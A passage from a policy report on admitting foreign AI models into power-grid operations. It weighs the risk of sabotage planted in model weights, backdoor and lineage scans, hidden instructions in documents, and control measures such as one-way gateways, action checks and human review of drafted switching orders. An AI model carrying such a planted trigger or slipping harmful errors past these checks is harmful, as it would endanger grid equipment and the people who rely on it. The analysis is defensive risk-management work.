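Graduated requirements would be harder to enforce than a flat ban because they leave room for discretion, which people can misuse. Clifford Chance notes that the Energy Secretary may exempt whole classes of transactions, although the order sets no legal standard for doing so. Inside a company, the manager who wants a product may also be the one who rates its risk as low. Staff who rely on a model are reluctant to give it up, even if its tasks have grown.

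An operator can limit this problem by writing down the requirements for each step before anyone proposes a product. The requirements also have to include a step from which the operator refuses the model. For a model from a state that the operator's government regards as hostile, it is sensible to start refusing at the step where the model drafts commands, relay settings or controller code. At lower steps, a person can usually compare the output with an original page or display. From that step upwards, a person can check the output, miss a subtle error and pass it on to equipment, and no test can establish that the model will not make such errors on purpose.

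With that upper limit, graduated requirements fit the evidence better than a company-wide ban or a uniform policy. A model's origin has a large effect on the risks of planted behaviour, data leaks and withdrawal, and little effect on the other risks. Planted behaviour can damage the grid only if the model's output can reach equipment. A company-wide ban would therefore spend effort on harmless office tasks, while a uniform policy would not account for the government behind the developer.

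### European control rooms and American models

European debate about American technology mostly concerns dependence rather than sabotage. In March 2025, about a hundred European companies and organisations, including Airbus and the cloud provider OVHcloud, asked the European Commission to reduce reliance on foreign technology and to favour European suppliers in public purchasing. Some signatories would gain from this preference. Their letter covered digital infrastructure in general, including AI, but did not specifically address control rooms.

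That June, a French Senate inquiry asked a Microsoft executive whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened. His answer concerned cloud services, but a transmission company that sends grid data to an American host would have no such guarantee either.

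Microsoft promised in April to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit might eventually restore a service, but it would not help a dispatcher on the evening the service is suspended. The Fable 5 interruption lasted 19 days, and courts often take longer.

Excluding American models would solve the problem of a supplier withdrawing them, but a European company can solve most of it by holding the weights itself and keeping enough staff to work without the model. It would still depend on an American supplier for later versions. For most European operators this is a better choice than exclusion, because sabotage by an ally is unlikely and they could manage without an agent that only drafts orders. It would not suit a company that had already cut the staff needed to work without the model.

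### Isolated foreign weights or a domestic host

An operator needs a model's weights to isolate it completely, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. American developers offer most of their best models only as hosted services, although Google and OpenAI publish weights for smaller ones. The French company Mistral also publishes weights. An operator that wants both isolation and a developer from a friendly country therefore has fewer models to choose from.

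The gap is clearest in long, difficult tasks. In the British and American cyber test described earlier, Kimi K3 got much less far than the leading American models. Differences are smaller in narrower work. In the Greek system, models from four countries completed nearly equal shares of their tasks. In NRT-Bench, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 lost only one more of the recorded sessions than Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5. Both results are good reasons to try an American or French open-weight model before accepting a Chinese one, though neither proves that such a model can do a particular operator's work.

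Price is also a weaker argument for Chinese models here than elsewhere. The large price difference applies to models that customers access over a network. If a power station downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machine, a Chinese model costs about the same to run as an American one of similar size.

The table compares the options for an American power station, assuming that the isolation works.

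| Concern | Chinese weights on an isolated machine | American weights on an isolated machine | American model on an American host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage planted for a hostile state | Possible, and tests may miss it | Much less likely | Much less likely |
| Plant data leaving the site | No | No | Yes, to the host |
| Changes without notice | No | No | Yes, unless the contract forbids them |
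| Sudden loss of service | Only if the station's own machine fails | Only if the station's own machine fails | Possible at any time |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Still a danger | Still a danger | Still a danger |
| Choice of models | Many of the strongest open-weight ones | Fewer | The most capable of all |

The middle option is clearly worse than both of the others only in its range of models. The two safeguards therefore conflict only when no domestic open-weight model can do the job, and the choice then depends on the task. For searching confidential drawings, the isolated Chinese model is usually better, because the main danger is a leak and the model cannot act on equipment. For drafting switching orders, the American host is better. A leak of grid data is serious, but an attacker must still act on it to cause harm, whereas a sabotaged draft can cause harm if a tired dispatcher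 misses the error.

A hosted model can still work with a one-way gateway, since the host can receive a copy of the data. However, the dispatcher has to be ready to lose the service at any moment.

### Both examples under the three policies

| Policy | Document assistant (Example A) | Control-room agent (Example B) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude models from named countries | Reject the Chinese model and install an American one | Admit it if the list names only China, reject it if the list includes the United States |
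| Same safeguards for every model | Admit it with a link to each original page and no internet access | Admit it with an action check, a gateway and a fallback, without asking which government could withdraw it |
| Requirements that grow with the consequences | Admit it on conditions if it clearly outperforms an American model | Refuse it as offered, and admit it if the supplier installs it on site |

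The last row gives the decisions recommended here. For Example A, the station should run its acceptance test on the Chinese model and on an American open-weight model of similar size, using the same questions. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, 30 are answered correctly only by the Chinese model and 20 only by the American one. The Chinese model leads by two percentage points, but two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in five. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, chance would produce the gap only about once in 170 times. A program can do most of the marking, because it only has to check whether the assistant returned the right page.

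A Chinese model that performs better may still not save enough time to justify the extra checks. If the assistant saves 7,500 of the 15,000 hours that staff at a plant like Diablo Canyon spend searching each year, a model that saves 1 percent more would save another 75 hours. Tracing a Chinese model's origin, scanning its weights and getting legal advice might take ten working days, or 80 hours. The station should therefore expect to choose the American model unless the Chinese one is much better. If it is, the station can admit it for document search, since the fitter still reads critical figures from the original page.

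In Example B, the supplier has not yet told the transmission company where the model runs or who can change it. That alone is reason to refuse the product as offered. The company should admit the agent for drafting if the supplier installs frozen weights on the company's premises, the origin record and lineage test show no Chinese base, and the agent passes the tests on the company's own grid. If the weights have a Chinese base, the company should not let the agent draft orders, even if the supplier is American and the tests went well. If the supplier can offer only a hosted version, the agent can still search published procedures, but without access to live grid data.

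The company should also ask whether the agent saves enough time to justify its safeguards. By the earlier figures, it saves the dispatchers 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, or about 2,430 hours a year. If one engineer works full time on testing, isolating and monitoring it, that takes perhaps 1,700 hours a year. This leaves a saving of only about 730 hours, and the second dispatcher's checks would use some of those.

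Cheaper redispatch could be worth more than the time saved. For a company that spends €100 million a year on redispatch, saving 1 percent would be worth €1 million. Nobody has yet shown that a language model would achieve this, and a conventional optimisation program might do it without these safeguards. The company should measure the saving during the trial, when it can compare the agent's drafts with the dispatchers' own orders and nobody acts on the drafts.

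Most of the cost in Example B is for the gateway, the action check and the practice shifts, which a transmission company would need even for a model from its own country. Foreign origin adds mainly the cost of a harder contract negotiation, a second tested model and enough staff for a long interruption. The staffing and cost figures in the table are the invented ones used above.

| | Document assistant (Example A) | Control-room agent (Example B) |
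|---|---|---|
| Decision | Admit for document search only, if it clearly outperforms an American model of similar size | Refuse as offered, admit for drafting only once the conditions are met |
| Ordinary commercial practice | Acceptance test, licence check, safe file format, hash check, staff accounts | The same, plus a contract covering confidentiality and support |
| Addition warranted by grid consequences | Link to the original page, critical figures taken from that page, no internet access, most sensitive drawings left out | One-way gateway, action check with voltages and N-1, about four minutes to review each draft, calls to crews, regular practice without the agent |
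| Further addition warranted by foreign origin | Full origin record, backdoor scan, legal review, tested American substitute | Frozen weights on site, lineage test, substitute from another jurisdiction, staff for several weeks without the agent |
| Extra cost | About ten working days for foreign origin, and some staff time for the rest | About one full-time engineer, a gateway and servers, and an extra dispatcher each day during an interruption |
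| Residual risk | Fitters trust a wrong summary and make the same mistake on two pumps | The action check uses a wrong line rating and the dispatcher accepts the harmful draft |
| Finding that would reverse the decision | An American model does as well, the scan finds a trigger, or fitters stop opening the original pages | The weights have a Chinese base, the dispatchers stop catching planted errors in drills, or the trial shows no useful saving |

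An American operator should also review its decision when the Energy Department publishes its rules. The department's request for information covered eight topics, including licensing, prequalification and measures for equipment already in use, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026). If the rules cover office software, the station in Example A may need a licence for a Chinese model that it could have replaced after a few weeks' testing.
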